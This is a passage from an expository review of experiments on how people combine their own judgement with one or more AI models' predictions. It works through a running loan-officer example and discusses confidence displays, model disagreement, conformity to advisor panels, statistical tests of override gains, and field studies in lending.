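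*Why not both?* (2025) tested whether seeing a model's confidence improves people's decisions, and whether explanations add anything. Participants (120 according to the abstract, 112 according to the methods section) judged whether people in census data earned more than $100,000, first alone and then with a model's help. One group saw only the model's prediction. A second also saw its confidence, and a third saw both of these plus how well the model identified each income group. The fourth saw all of this and charts of the features that influenced the model.

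The researchers chose cases on which the model was right 75% of the time, close to participants' accuracy without it. People who saw only the model's prediction did not significantly beat 75%, but all three groups that saw its confidence did. Adding explanations did not clearly improve accuracy, but it helped people identify the features that mattered and predict the model's answers.

In three of the four groups, people improved significantly when they were unsure and the model was confident. When they were confident and the model wasn't, its help made almost no difference. When both were confident, people with explanations became slightly less accurate, perhaps because the explanations made them rely too much on the model. Participants' own confidence had about three times as large an effect as the model's confidence on how much they said they relied on the model.

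A loan officer with no opinion about the plumber resembles the unsure participants, who gained most from a confident model. But those participants saw only one model's confidence. She has two models, and if both are confident and disagree, she can't simply defer to the confident one. The experiment also does not show whether people can tell a well-calibrated confidence score from a badly calibrated one.

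The figures for each income group were meant to help with this by showing how far to trust the model's confidence. They gave the model's recall, the share of people in a group that the model correctly identifies. *Why not both?* treats low recall as a sign that predictions that someone is in that group are often wrong, but recall doesn't measure this. Suppose 100 of 1,000 borrowers default, and a model flags 80 of them along with 80 who repay. Its recall for defaulters is 80%, yet only half of its warnings are right. When the black box predicts that the plumber will default, the officer needs to know how often such warnings are right, especially when the scoring rule predicts repayment.

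## Using agreement, disagreement and one's own first judgement

Before the loan officer looks into the reasons for the second prediction, she can see whether it matches the first. At her bank, agreement should raise her confidence in the black box from 85% to 88.2%, and disagreement should lower it to 66.7%.

In experiments, agreement has sometimes reassured people when it had no bearing on whether the advice was right. Disagreement has led some people to take longer to decide and others to fall back on their own opinion. In one study, it had no effect.

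### A second opinion on every case

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked 428 people to judge whether each of the same 20 film reviews was positive or negative. Everyone saw recommendations from an AI that was correct on 15 of the reviews. Some people saw only the AI's recommendation, while others also saw the opinion of a peer, a crowd worker who had judged the review earlier without seeing the AI's answer. The peers were in three groups, which agreed with the AI on about 77%, 50% and 30% of the reviews.

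People who saw a peer's opinion followed the AI less, both when it was wrong and when it was right. With the peers who agreed most often, overreliance fell by 12.0 percentage points and underreliance rose by 6.1. Because the AI was wrong on only five of the 20 reviews, these changes add up to a loss of about 1.6 points in overall accuracy, though the differences in accuracy between the groups could have been due to chance. If the changes stayed the same size, second opinions would improve accuracy only when the AI was right less than about 66% of the time.

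A single disagreement is closer to the officer's situation. A regression by Lu and colleagues implies that a typical person without a second opinion overruled the AI 13% of the time when it was right and 21% when it was wrong. When a peer from the most agreeable group contradicted the AI, those figures rose to 33% and 45%. The contradiction made people more sceptical of the AI but no better at telling when it was wrong. If the loan officer overruled the black box at these higher rates, she would be right in about 90 of the 150 conflicts, ten fewer than if she always followed it.

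People also reacted strongly to poor second opinions. The reported agreement rates imply that the most agreeable peers were right about 72% of the time and the least agreeable only 42%, which is worse than chance. Yet disagreement from the least agreeable peers reduced reliance on the AI by a similar amount.

Lu and colleagues suggest that people used the level of agreement as a shortcut for judging how accurate the AI was in general, and put little effort into judging whether it was right about a particular review. Their timing data support this, since the median participant finished the whole experiment in 176 seconds, which is less than nine seconds for each review of almost 300 words. People took longer when their peers disagreed with the AI more often, but most still can't have read the reviews closely. A loan officer working on the plumber's file has more time to use the warning.

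In a second experiment, with 516 people, some participants read that the second opinion came from another AI trained with a different algorithm. The stated source made no detectable difference. All four groups with second opinions underrelied more than people without them, and two were significantly less accurate. The setup closely resembles the officer's two models, except that the second opinions all came from the crowd workers. A real second model would probably make mistakes on different reviews.

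A third experiment let people ask for a second opinion, but only about a third of them ever did. The most encouraging result came from the 31 people who asked at least once and had access to the most agreeable peers. They followed the AI in 47% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 61% for similar people who had no second opinions, and their underreliance did not rise significantly. Their accuracy was 73% compared with 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Because they chose to ask, they may also have differed from the comparison group in ways the researchers could not match.

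A bank could copy this by showing the scoring rule only on request. The officer would then see fewer misleading conflicts, but she would also miss conflicts when she had no doubts about the black box, which may be when she most needs a warning.

In *Dissenting Explanations*, some people saw a second model's opposing prediction and the words that supported it, while others saw a single model's words for and against its prediction. The first group followed fewer wrong predictions, so extra information alone does not seem to explain why people become more sceptical.

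### Three and five advisors

With more than two advisors, people can see how large the majority is. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AI advisors. Each person made 50 predictions on one of three questions: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. For each prediction, they gave a first answer, read each advisor's prediction with a short written explanation, and gave a final answer. The advisors were decision trees, and each was right in 35 of the 50 cases (70%), compared with about 64% for people's first answers.

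Accuracy was higher with three advisors than with one for income (73.7% compared with 70.6%) and dating (68% compared with 64%). The number of advisors made no significant difference for reoffending, and five advisors were not significantly better than one in any task. If the advisors had made their errors independently, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But trees that learn from the same data tend to get the same cases wrong, so adding advisors helps less than those figures imply.

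How people responded to a split also limited the gain. The table covers cases where someone's first answer differed from the majority of the five advisors. Each cell shows how often people kept their answer when it was right, then how often they kept it when it was wrong.

| Task | All five advisors agreed | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20% / 1% | 51% / 20% | 68% / 69% |
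| Reoffending | 58% / 32% | 50% / 65% | 84% / 78% |
| Dating | 44% / 37% | 62% / 57% | 67% / 76% |

When all five advisors contradicted them about someone's income, people almost always gave way, even in 80% of the cases where they had been right. One dissenting advisor made them keep more of their right answers on that task. When the panel split three to two, they mostly kept their own answer, about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. The percentages are rough, because people varied widely and few of them can have had many right answers that the whole panel contradicted.

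Final answers were significantly more accurate than first answers when the panel split four to one, but not when it split three to two. Near-even splits also left people less confident than before they saw the advice, and the drop was significant for predictions of income and reoffending. Tsuchiya and Baba think so much disagreement confused people.

People seem to have undervalued three-to-two majorities. If five advisors are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a unanimous panel is right 99% of the time and a four-to-one majority 93%. A three-to-two majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single advisor, because two votes on each side cancel out, leaving one. But when the advice differed from their first answer about income, people switched to a three-to-two majority's answer only 30% of the time and to a single advisor's 54% of the time. This may have been partly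 justified, since cases that divide the advisors are probably harder than average.

When the officer's two models disagree, the black box is right twice as often as the transparent model, so relying on her own opinion instead would usually mean ignoring useful evidence. If the models were equally accurate, their predictions would cancel out and she could reasonably rely on her own opinion.

### Whether people conform to several models

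Psychologists distinguish between conforming to a group because one assumes the others are more likely to be right and conforming to avoid standing out. In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, volunteers answered questions with plainly visible answers after other people had all given the same wrong answer. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), the volunteers answered wrongly 2.8% of the time when one other person had given the wrong answer, 12.8% when two had and 33.3% when three had.

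Tsuchiya and Baba found some signs of both reasons with AI advisors. One participant wrote that when the AI kept contradicting them, "the majority seemed more correct". Another found repeated similar opinions "pressuring". Among people with five advisors on the reoffending task, those who reported more pressure switched to the majority more often. In two of the groups with several advisors, people who considered the AI more intelligent than themselves also switched more often.

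The evidence for social pressure is weak, though. The researchers tested 18 such correlations and found three significant, when chance alone would produce about one. On a scale from 0 to 6, average reported pressure never rose above 1.6. In a further study of 88 people, giving three advisors names, faces and a conversational tone had no detectable effect on accuracy or on how often people followed the majority. Most of the conformity probably came from people treating agreement as evidence, which is sensible if they allow for errors that the advisors share.

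The loan officer can disagree with both models only when they agree with each other. Suppose that in those cases she judges 83% of applicants correctly, whether the models are right or wrong. Over 1,000 loans, she would disagree with both models correctly about 83 times and wrongly about 127 times. The models would be right in about 60% of these disagreements, so deferring to them would usually be correct. But that is far below the 88.2% she would expect if she knew only that the models agreed, and a bank might well want her to look at such a file again.

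### Agreement within a single system

Agreement can also persuade people when it is uninformative. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. The language model GPT-5.1 had assessed each car three times, once from photographs and the price, once from technical details and the price, and once from everything together. Half of the participants saw only the overall assessment, while the others also saw the two separate ones.

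The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right for 75% of them, both when the separate assessments agreed and when they disagreed. People therefore had no reason to trust the advice more when the assessments agreed. The table shows what people did.

| | Overall advice only | Separate assessments also shown |
|---|---|---|
| **When the assessments agreed** | | |
| Followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
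| Overruled wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| **When the assessments disagreed** | | |
| Followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Overruled wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Visible agreement made people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. This raised their accuracy on these cars by 3.8 points, but only because the AI was more accurate than they were. If the AI had been less accurate than they were, following it more often would have made their decisions worse.

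Mishra and colleagues suggest that people treated the two assessments as separate sources that confirmed each other, although both came from the same language model, which could make the same mistake twice. They cite earlier research in which people counted dependent sources as independent confirmation even after being told to count only independent support. They also suggest herding as an explanation, meaning that people follow the apparent majority even when they have doubts.

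Visible disagreement had almost no effect. Mishra and colleagues argue that people left useful information unused. Their evidence is that people overruled wrong advice more often when the assessments disagreed (46.5%) than when they agreed (31.2%), but this is weak support. The overall advice was equally accurate in both groups of cars, so nobody could have gained by treating disagreement itself as a sign of error. A smaller difference, 46.2% compared with 37.5%, also appeared among people who never saw the separate assessments, so the mistakes may have been easier to spot in the cars where the assessments disagreed. Only eight cars in each group had wrong advice, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

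Disagreement might still help a person decide when to act on her own doubts. But when the hidden assessments disagreed, even people who saw only the overall advice overruled wrong advice about 1.5 times as often as right advice. To beat an AI that is right 75% of the time, they needed to overrule wrong advice more than three times as often as right advice.

The researchers offer several reasons why people might ignore a visible conflict. The screen showed that the assessments disagreed but did not explain what this meant for the advice. The assessment from the photographs tended to find prices reasonable, so people may have learned little from its disagreement. The written explanations did not help, because each supported only its own assessment and none explained the conflict. People also received no feedback on outcomes, so they could not learn what a conflict meant. The study did not record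 whether they looked at the separate assessments.

The display may be another reason. There were only two possible answers, so one of the separate assessments always matched the overall advice. Participants may have seen a two-to-one majority for the advice where the researchers saw a conflict.

### The first judgement as a tie-breaker

The officer's own first judgement creates a similar majority. She and the scoring rule outnumber the black box if she thinks the plumber will repay, and she and the black box outnumber the scoring rule if she thinks he will default. One model will agree with her whatever she thinks, so being in the majority does not make her more likely to be right. The odds of 2 to 1 in favour of the black box already account for the scoring rule's disagreement. Her judgement is the only new information, and its value depends on how accurate she is when the models disagree.

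Suppose she judges 62% of conflicts correctly, equally often whichever model is right. Her judgement would divide the 150 conflicts as follows.

| Her first judgement matches | Conflicts | Black box right | Scoring rule right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The black box | 81 | 62 | 19 |
| The scoring rule | 69 | 38 | 31 |

When she and the scoring rule both disagree with the black box, they are right in only 31 of 69 cases, or 45%. She should still follow the black box, though with much less confidence than before. Letting the majority decide every conflict would mean deciding them all herself, which helps only if she is right more often than the black box. When she agrees with the black box, she can be more confident in it, because its chance of being right rises from 67% to 77%.

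Her judgement is less useful if she thinks like the scoring rule. That can happen if both rely on the same missed payments, or if she has absorbed the rule through long use. Suppose she sides with the rule in 30 of the 50 conflicts where it is right and in 55 of the 100 where it is wrong. She then agrees with the rule in 85 conflicts, and it is right in 30 of them, or 35%. That is only slightly higher than the rule's 33% chance of being right before she consulted her own judgement.

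People may find it hard to give their first judgement so little weight. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. When an AI contradicted someone's first answer, people accepted the correction only 34% of the time if the AI was right, and kept their own right answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong. Much of the second figure comes from a general reluctance to change one's mind rather than from good judgement.

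Berger and colleagues also calculated what would happen if another person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled each of these disagreements. That person would have agreed with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and disagreed with it 47% of the time when it was wrong. The second figure is below half, which suggests that people often made the same mistakes as the AI.

These results give a rough idea of how useful an independent first judgement might be to the loan officer. In every 34 disagreements, the AI was right in about 21 and the first person in about 13. A second person, judging independently, would have broken the tie correctly in about 21, which on average is no better than always following the AI. That is still better than the roughly 17 or 18 that people got right when they answered first and then saw the AI's advice. The loan officer would have to do better than the independent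 judges here for her vote to improve on the black box.

People also use their first judgement to decide how good a model is. In *BiasEye* (2024), people who screened applications with a model's help strongly trusted scores close to their own. When the gap was large, they tended to question their own decisions. One wondered why they had given an applicant 1 point when the model predicted about 5. Such doubts can be useful if they lead someone to reread the application. But if the officer judged two conflicting models by how well they matched her own view, she would trust whichever one agreed with her.

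Her first judgement can count as separate evidence only if she forms it before she sees either prediction. If she reads the scoring rule's reasons and then decides that the plumber will probably repay, her opinion may be little more than a repetition of the rule's prediction.

### When one advisor is readable and the other more accurate

None of these experiments paired a readable advisor with a more accurate black box. The advisors in Tsuchiya and Baba's panels were equally accurate and gave explanations in the same form. Lu and colleagues presented one AI as the main advisor and gave no reasons for either opinion. Mishra and colleagues showed parts of a single system.

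A disagreement between the officer's two models could be more useful than the disagreements in these studies, because she can check whether the scoring rule's five lines leave something out. The participants who ignored the conflict over a car's price had no comparable way to find its cause.

But a readable rule may have too much influence when it disagrees. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022), people considered decision aids more predictable, accurate and useful when the aids judged as humans do, and were more willing to accept opposing advice from such aids. A rule about missed payments and years with the bank probably resembles the officer's own reasoning more than a model with several hundred inputs does. She might therefore overestimate the rule's accuracy and overrule the black box too often. Knowing that the black box has the better record could counteract this, or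 it could make her defer to the black box even when she has found a good reason not to.

Agreement between the two models creates a different risk. If both predict that the plumber will repay, the scoring rule's reasons may seem to explain both predictions, but they explain only the rule's own.

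## How well people have done when models disagreed

An experiment that reproduced the loan officer's position would give each participant two predictions per case, one from a transparent model and one from a more accurate black box, and would separately score decisions on cases where the predictions conflict. The experiments that come closest each leave out part of this design.

Pan and colleagues come closest to testing how well people choose between disagreeing models, because their user chooses between a readable rule and a black box for each case. But they asked people how much accuracy they would give up for a readable prediction, and did not measure whether people picked the correct prediction when the two disagreed. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, each participant worked with either a clear model or a black box, so nobody had to choose between the two.

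The college admissions experiment in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* used two models that often disagreed about an applicant, but each decision-maker saw only one model's score. The researchers wanted to know how much an arbitrary choice of model affects the human decision, which they call algorithmic sensitivity. This measure does not depend on whether the decision is correct, so an admissions officer who ignored both models would have a sensitivity of zero, however bad her judgement was.

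In *Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions*, Gadzinski and Castello (2022) have a person use a black box to improve a transparent model before anyone decides a case. The transparent model is a fast-and-frugal tree, a short series of questions in which every question can settle the decision. One such tree rejects applicants who have been in their current job for five years or less, then rejects those who have ever defaulted, and approves everyone else. Gadzinski and Castello train neural networks on the same variables and plot how pairs of variables interact in the networks' predictions. A person then chooses which interactions to add to the tree as new branches, with at most one extra branch at each question. On a dataset of short-term loans in the UK, this made the trees significantly more accurate and kept them readable.

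A bank could improve its scoring rule in the same way, by looking for the kinds of applicant for whom the rule is consistently less accurate than the black box. That would remove some conflicts, but it would not show how well an officer handles the rest.

### What a claim of success has to show

If the officer accepts every shared prediction, her accuracy differs from the black box's only because of the cases in which she overrules it. In the earlier example, she overruled it on 45 of 1,000 loans and was right on 30 of them. If her overrides were as likely to be wrong as right, she would get 30 or more of the 45 right only about 2% of the time, so the result is unlikely to be luck. This comparison is McNemar's test, which ignores the cases in which she and the black box gave the same answer.

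A smaller study with the same percentages would provide very little evidence. In 200 loans, the models would disagree on 30, and the officer would overrule the black box on nine of those, six times correctly. Her accuracy would again be 1.5 points above the black box's, but an officer with no real advantage would do at least that well about a quarter of the time.

The number of different conflicts matters as well as the number of decisions. If 500 people each judge the same six conflicts, the study has 3,000 decisions but may show only that people are good at those six. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* had 240 participants and only eight cars in each group with wrong advice.

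Studies that give people and the model different sets of cases need far more data, because ordinary differences between the sets can hide a small gain. The bank would need more than 4,000 loans in each set to tell 86.5% from 85% this way.

Picking out the successes afterwards can also make people seem better than the black box when they aren't. Suppose 20 loan officers each overrule the black box nine times, and all are exactly as accurate as it is in the long run. About five of them will get at least six overrides right. If the bank published only their results, it would seem to have found five experts. The same thing can happen if an analyst tests enough types of applicant and reports only those where people did better. A second batch of loans would expose the mistake, because the apparent experts would do no better than their colleagues.

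A study that scores only the cases where the models disagree can miss mistakes people make on the cases where they agree. If the officer also rejected some correct predictions that both models made, she could lose part of her gain, but her score on the disagreements would still be 115 out of 150.

### A second network as an alarm

Fridman and colleagues report a large gain from using one machine's disagreement to send another machine's cases to a person. With a person settling the conflicts between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, the error rate on ImageNet photographs falls from 8.0% to 2.8%. These are top-5 errors, which means that a network counts as right if the correct label is among its five best guesses. (The fall from 25.2% to 10.7% described earlier is for the best guess alone.)

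However, no person actually resolved the disagreements. The networks' best guesses differed on 11,645 photographs, or 23.3% of the set, and Fridman and colleagues assumed that a person would label all of them correctly. The 2.8% is the share of photographs on which the two best guesses matched and the correct label was missing from ResNet-50's top five.

If the person makes errors on a share *q* of the conflicts, the overall top-5 error rate is:

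$$2.8\% + 23.3\% \times q$$

With *q* at 10%, the error rate would be 5.1%, still a clear improvement. With *q* above about 22%, the error rate would be higher than the 8.0% that ResNet-50 achieves without help. A person who gave one label for each photograph and was right 70% of the time would raise the error rate to 9.8%, though she would be held to a stricter rule than the network, which gets five guesses. Some of these photographs are probably difficult for people too, since two good networks had difficulty with them.

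A perfect checker would have reduced errors even if she had checked photographs chosen at random. Fridman and colleagues tested this with the same number of photographs, and the error rate fell to 6.2%. Her perfect accuracy therefore accounts for 1.8 points of the improvement, and sending her the photographs on which the models disagreed accounts for the other 3.4.

Those 3.4 points reflect how strongly ResNet-50's errors cluster in the conflicts, which the researchers did measure. Its top-5 error rate was 22.2% where the networks disagreed and about 3.7% where they agreed. Disagreement was therefore a good guide to where a check would be most useful, even though the two networks had similar designs and had learned from the same photographs. These error rates don't show how well anyone would do the checking.

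Fridman and colleagues claim that disagreement is enough to "arbitrarily improve the accuracy" of the whole system when a person supervises the conflicts. With the rule they used for photographs, the improvement stops at 2.8%, because nobody reviews the errors that the networks share. A more sensitive rule would send more cases to the person. If it sent every case, the system would be exactly as accurate as she is.

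Their second application was driving. The primary system was Tesla's Autopilot, whose workings were hidden from the researchers, and the other was a neural network they trained on recordings from 16 Tesla cars. When the two steering angles differed by more than a set amount, the combined system alerted the driver. In a demonstration on the road, a screen in the car showed the driver both systems' steering commands.

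The researchers tested the alarm on recordings of disengagements, moments when either the driver or Autopilot ended automated steering. It predicted 90.4% of them, counting only those that human annotators had labelled as challenging. An alarm that never stopped would have predicted all of them, so the figure means little without the rate of false alarms. Most importantly for arbitration, the figure measures whether the machines disagreed before automated steering ended, not which machine was steering better or whether the driver then did the right thing.

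### When the AI alone beats people who use it

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) collects earlier experiments in which people made decisions with an AI that explained its predictions. Those studies had reported success because people did better with the AI than without it. The paper compares the same results with how well the AI did alone.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI |
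|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews, another study | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Predicting income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the nutrition of meals | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Predicting house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

In every row, letting the AI decide would have been the best policy. The same was true in studies of loan defaults, patients at risk of low blood oxygen, and a quiz game. Bansal and colleagues mention one possible exception, a 2005 study of book recommendations.

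The accuracy figures help explain why. A person whose own judgement differs from an AI's must meet the same condition to beat the AI as the loan officer with two models. In the first study of hotel reviews, people were wrong 48.9% of the time and the AI 13%. Even if they never made the same mistake, the AI would have been right in 79% of their disagreements. To beat it, people would have had to overrule it at least 3.8 times as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In the income task, the ratio had to be at least 1.4, and people with the AI came within two percentage points of the AI's accuracy.

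Bansal and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which the AI was about as accurate as the average person. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. This time, people working with the AI were more accurate than people alone or the AI alone in every condition. The researchers scored all decisions, so the result includes any losses in cases where the person and the AI had first agreed.

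This is good evidence that people can sometimes do better than both sources of advice, one of which is their own first judgement. But when there are two possible answers and both sources are equally accurate, a person gains by overruling the AI even slightly more often when it is wrong than when it is right. The loan officer needs to overrule it more than twice as often when it is wrong as when it is right.

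The researchers matched the accuracies by choosing which cases to include, and that may also have helped people. Suppose people correct half of an AI's errors and wrongly overrule it in 5% of the cases it gets right. On 100 ordinary cases, of which the AI gets 95 right, they correct about 2.5 errors and introduce almost five, so they do worse than the AI. If a researcher instead selects 100 cases of which the AI gets only 80 right, the same people correct 10 errors and introduce four, so they beat the AI by six points. Bansal and colleagues say they selected cases to leave room for improvement. That isn't a flaw in their study of explanations, but it means a bank cannot expect the same gain on its ordinary applicants.

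They also tested whether seeing the AI's reasons helped. In a pilot, 150 people judged 50 beer reviews with help from a logistic regression, a linear formula that would be far too long for anyone to read through because it has a weight for every word. A third of the participants saw only the prediction and the model's confidence. Another third also saw the words that counted most towards the prediction, and the rest saw the words that counted most towards each of the two answers. Neither display significantly changed overall accuracy. Highlighting words for the predicted answer slightly helped people when the model was right and hurt them when it was wrong. The effect was weaker when people saw words for both answers, presumably because seeing both led them to consider the alternative.

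The main experiments gave a similar result. People with the AI's help were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but they did about equally well whether they saw explanations or only the prediction and its confidence. This was also true of a display that showed reasons for the alternative only when the AI was unsure.

The clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues checked fit this record. Clinicians working with an AI outperformed the AI alone only where they had already been more accurate than it. Bansal and colleagues say a team can still succeed when one party is much more accurate, because the weaker one may make different mistakes, but they expect this to be harder to observe.

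An AI's own accuracy may also be the wrong thing to maximise when a person makes the final decision. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) tested this with hiring decisions. One group received recommendations from an algorithm designed to make the best decisions by itself, while other groups used algorithms designed to complement human decisions. Participants made the right decision 78.1% of the time overall, and over 81% of the time with the best of the complementary algorithms. A more complicated design that should have been better in theory did no better, perhaps because people found it hard to use.

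These participants had advice from only one algorithm and spent about twelve minutes on the experiment, but a similar principle would apply to the bank's second model. A scoring rule with 80% accuracy could be more useful to the officer than one with 82% if she can more easily recognise when it is right and the black box is wrong.

### Gains and losses outside the laboratory

Results from workplaces are less uniform. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises several field experiments. In one, Kesavan and colleagues let employees of an American car-parts chain adjust the forecasts used by an inventory algorithm. Those changes raised profits by 4.92% on average, and helped most with high-margin products, products from large suppliers and products with little sales history. When a product has little history, the algorithm has little data to learn from,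 and an employee may know something the data leave out.

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to study whether customers benefit when a human adviser takes part in AI-based investment advice. According to the editors, her involvement did not make the advice worse, and customers trusted it more and followed it more often, especially when it recommended riskier investments. But the researchers could not attribute this benefit to a perception that the human and the AI together gave better advice. A bank can therefore have a good reason to keep an adviser involved even if she never improves a prediction, and greater customer trust is not evidence that she does.

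### Loan evaluators who beat their algorithm

The most encouraging evidence for the loan officer comes from a field experiment in lending, reported in *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025). Evaluators first decided on each loan application alone, then saw an algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The researchers varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant, and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale.

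In all four combinations, the final decisions were better than those of either the evaluators or the algorithm alone. Tian Lu, one of the three researchers, writes in *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, a summary of his work, that the team judged decisions by both correct approvals and correct refusals. Disclosing the algorithm's rationale increased the gain when evaluators had rich information but reduced it when they had limited information. This may be because evaluators with limited information had less to check the rationale against, so it mainly persuaded them.

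Lu told ASU News, in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that following it was sensible in most cases. The gain came from evaluators correcting a relatively small set of errors, while evaluators who disagreed too much made decisions worse. This matches the arithmetic for an accurate black box. The experiment differs from most earlier ones, in which people working with a more accurate AI did worse than the AI alone.

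The number of overrides also matters. If evaluators overruled the algorithm in 40 out of 2,000 applications, and were right in 24 and wrong in 16, they would gain eight correct decisions, or 0.4 percentage points. People with no real advantage over the algorithm would do at least that well about 13% of the time. With ten times as many applications and the same proportions, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

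The evaluators' most useful cue was what the researchers call algorithm self-contradiction, which Lu describes as a rationale whose highlighted factors appear inconsistent with one another. For example, an algorithm might recommend rejecting an applicant even though most of the factors it displays count in her favour. When evaluators encountered such a contradiction, they were more likely to overrule the algorithm, and more likely to be right when they did.

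The experiment did not assign contradictions to applications at random, because its comparison of the four combinations did not require it. Applications with contradictory rationales may therefore differ in other ways, such as having unusually mixed records, and evaluators may have reacted to those records instead. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to know when to overrule the algorithm, as long as contradictions continue to go with errors. But a bank that wanted to train its officers to look for contradictions would need stronger evidence that noticing them improved decisions. Contradictions in a displayed rationale also cannot explain the whole gain, because evaluators who did not see the rationale beat the algorithm too.

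Lu says that disclosure made overrides more selective without making them much more frequent. This describes evaluators with rich information better than those with limited information, for whom disclosure reduced the gain. He also says that collaboration reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing the number of approved borrowers who defaulted. Such a correction could matter for the plumber's application, since the black box predicts default and the scoring rule predicts repayment.

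### A related experiment with default rates

Lu and Zhang also studied microloans in *1 + 1 > 2?* (2025), which reports a field experiment with a large Asian lender. Some evaluators saw 12 common items about each applicant, such as income and payment history. Others saw another 60, including online shopping, phone use and how often the applicant visited cinemas or hospitals, according to *Better together* (2025), an article from the W. P. Carey School of Business.

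With the larger set of information, the default rate was 10.6% for people deciding alone, 5.2% for the AI alone, and 3.1% for people who worked with the AI and saw its explanations. People improved on the AI only when they had both the larger set of information and the explanations. The paper attributes the improvement to active rethinking, in which evaluators connected the newly visible items with facts they had overlooked. For instance, the AI gave heavy weight to spending on online games, which favoured men, and people who saw this tended to reduce the bias.

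The default rate is an incomplete measure of success because it covers only the applicants who received a loan. Suppose an AI approves 500 applicants and 26 of them default, a rate of 5.2%. An evaluator then refuses 100 of the 500, including 14 who would have defaulted. The default rate falls to 3%, but she has also refused 86 people who would have repaid, so she has made 72 fewer correct decisions than the AI. Lower default rates would be much stronger evidence of success if they were reported with the number of good applicants refused.

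*The Power of Disagreement* avoids this problem by counting correct refusals as well as correct approvals. That may also be why it found gains in all four combinations, while *1 + 1 > 2?* found a gain only when rich information came with explanations. If evaluators mostly approve good applicants whom the algorithm would have refused, the number of correct decisions rises, but the default rate may hardly change.

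### From the evaluators to an officer with two models

The evaluators in both lending experiments had only one algorithm. In *The Power of Disagreement*, it was compared with their own first decisions rather than with a scoring rule like the officer's. They had also made a decision before they saw the algorithm disagree, whereas the officer can see two conflicting predictions before choosing either.

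If the black box's stated reasons contradicted each other, that could give her a reason to overrule it, which a fault in the scoring rule could not. She would see the contradiction only if the bank displayed those reasons, and an explanation added to a black box may not match what it computed. The bank would have to check past cases where the two models disagreed to see whether the black box was wrong more often when its displayed reasons clashed.

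Wang and colleagues found that differences in how evaluators and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but did not increase the gain. If the same is true of two models, giving the bank's officers a scoring rule that differs more from the black box would not by itself help them. They would see more disagreements and would still need a way to tell in which of them the black box is wrong.

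## Fixed rules for combining the models and the person

The loan officer who gets 115 of the 150 conflicts right is more accurate than either model, but the bank might do better without her. In the earlier example, following the scoring rule for self-employed applicants and the black box for everyone else gave 120 right answers, and the bank could automate that choice with a spreadsheet. The bank should therefore compare the officer not only with each model alone but also with the best fixed rule it can write from its own records.

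How good such a rule can be depends on the information it uses. With only the two predictions, it can distinguish just two kinds of conflict: those in which the black box predicts default and the scoring rule repayment, and the reverse. All conflicts of one kind look the same to it, so its best policy is to follow whichever model is right more often in that kind. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the shares of all cases that fall into the two kinds, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ the black box's accuracy in each. The highest possible arbitration accuracy is:

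$$h_{\max} = \frac{d_1\max(b_1,\,1-b_1) + d_2\max(b_2,\,1-b_2)}{d_1+d_2}$$

If the black box is the more accurate model on both kinds of conflict, this equals *b*, its accuracy on all conflicts. In the earlier split, the black box was right in 55 of 100 conflicts of one kind and 45 of 50 of the other, so no rule of this sort could get more than 100 of the 150 right.

The limit is higher if each model is better in a different kind of conflict. Suppose the black box is right in only 40 of the 90 conflicts where it predicts default, but in all 60 where it predicts repayment. It is still right in 100 overall. If the bank refused only applicants for whom both models predicted default, it would approve everyone in these conflicts and be right in 50 of the first kind and 60 of the second, or 110 in total. A bank should count the two kinds separately before concluding that the predictions alone can't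 help.

A rule that also uses the black box's confidence can do even better. Suppose the black box is right in 20 of the 50 conflicts where it is less than 60% confident, and in 80 of the other 100. Following the scoring rule in those 50 and the black box in the rest gives 30 + 80 = 110 right answers. The bank has to learn that cut-off from past conflicts, because always following the more confident model can fail every time, as it did in the example with 200 loans. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* similarly combines a person's prediction with a machine's, allowing for differences in how people and algorithms express confidence.

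No such rule can use a fact missing from the bank's records. If the officer knows that the plumber has just lost his largest customer, she has something to add even to the best rule.

### Giving some cases to a readable rule

Some researchers build the choice between the models into a single system, whereas interpretable companions leave it to the user. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, first check each case against a short set of rules that predict yes. If none apply, they check it against a set of rules that predict no, and if none of those apply either, the black box decides. The share of cases that the rules decide is the hybrid's "transparency", a measure that *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018) had already defined. It ranges from zero for a black box alone to 100% for a readable model alone.

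An algorithm chooses the rules by trying to minimise:

$$\text{error rate} + \alpha_1 \times \text{number of conditions} - \alpha_2 \times \text{transparency}$$

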